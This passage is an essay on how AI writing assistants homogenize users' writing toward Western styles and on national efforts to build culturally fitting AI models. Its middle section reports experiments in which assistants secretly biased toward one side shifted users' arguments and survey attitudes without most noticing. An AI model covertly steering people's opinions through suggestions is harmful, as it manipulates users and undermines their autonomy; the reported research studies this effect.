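Writing assistants don't need to attract the user's attention, because the user has already chosen the subject. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write short pieces about topics such as a favorite food or festival. Some wrote without AI, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

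The suggestions tended to suit an American writer. When an Indian participant typed "S" to begin naming the actor Shah Rukh Khan, the assistant might offer Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, but Indians had to correct them more often, so each suggestion saved them less work. With the assistant, Indians' writing became more like Americans'. They described Indian food and festivals in more general terms, as if explaining them to a foreigner, and left out details that an Indian reader would recognize.

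This change in style occurred during one session, and some Indians might want to write like Americans, for example when applying to an American company. But people learn to describe their customs partly by reading other people's descriptions. If most of what a child reads about Diwali comes from writers who use the same AI assistant, she may grow up with a general description of the festival.

AI writing assistants can change people's opinions as well as their wording. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that secretly favored one side were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterward.

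Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with more than 2,500 people on topics including standardized testing and the death penalty. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that it was biased. The suggestions had more influence than similar arguments presented as a list, possibly because people who accept a suggestion treat the sentence as their own. Warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. Such warnings had helped somewhat in experiments where the AI argued openly, perhaps because those participants could tell which words were the AI's.

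These assistants were deliberately biased, and no one has tracked users of a commercial assistant over several years. But the experiments suggest why Kalla's result may not apply to writing. His chatbot could argue its position only when the subject came up, and it had to disagree with the user to do so. A writing assistant can contribute to every sentence a clerk writes, on any subject, without disagreeing with her.

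### Building models at home

Many governments now support their own AI models. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a model trained on more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, which only about 60,000 people speak. Singapore has paid for models that handle Southeast Asian languages, and India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates fund national efforts. Governments' reasons include jobs, security and keeping access to AI if a foreign supplier cuts them off, but many also say they want AI that reflects local culture.

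Few small countries can build every part of an AI system themselves. Singapore's developers adapted models from Meta and Google, and later one from the Chinese company Alibaba. South Korea sought more independence by organizing a contest for homegrown models. In January 2026 it eliminated an entry from Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because the entry contained a component from Alibaba.

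A model can also be fluent in a language without reflecting its speakers' culture. Tarek Naous and colleagues (2024) gave Arabic sentences to several models, including Jais, which developers in the United Arab Emirates built for Arabic speakers. When a sentence described going out with friends for a drink after evening prayers, models sometimes suggested alcohol. Even models trained only on Arabic text favored Western names, foods and places. Much Arabic text online discusses Western subjects, so a model can learn Western associations from it without any English training data.

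*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal et al., 2025) reached a similar result by comparing Indian-built and global models with national surveys of Indian values. The Indian models matched those values no better than the global ones did. An average American's answers were closer to Indians' answers than any Indian model's were.

These results concern everyday customs, so they need not conflict with Buyl and colleagues' finding that models reflect their makers, which concerns political views. A developer can decide how a model describes a president and check a few hundred answers by hand. Chinese rules also require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values." It is harder to list everything people take for granted about weddings, debts or grandparents. A government may therefore find it much easier to build a model that is loyal to the government than one that shares its people's customs, and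 a restrained society funding a model would want to know which kind it was getting.

A cheaper alternative is to tell a foreign model who its users are. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) compared answers from OpenAI's models with values surveys from around the world. By default, the answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. In *Fluent but Foreign*, however, this kind of instruction did not close the gap for India. The society would also depend on the foreign supplier, which could change the model at any time.

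A domestic model can only protect the people who use it. If a foreign assistant is better at chemistry homework, students will ask it about chemistry, and then about everything else. A government could ban the foreign assistant, but it would then have to accept worse tools or pay much of what it costs to keep up with the leading developers. It could instead pay people to record how they cook, argue, marry and mourn, and give the recordings to every developer, including foreign ones. This would cost much less than building a model and might do more to make AI fit the society, but it would also give a detailed account of those customs to any neighboring country that wanted to change them.
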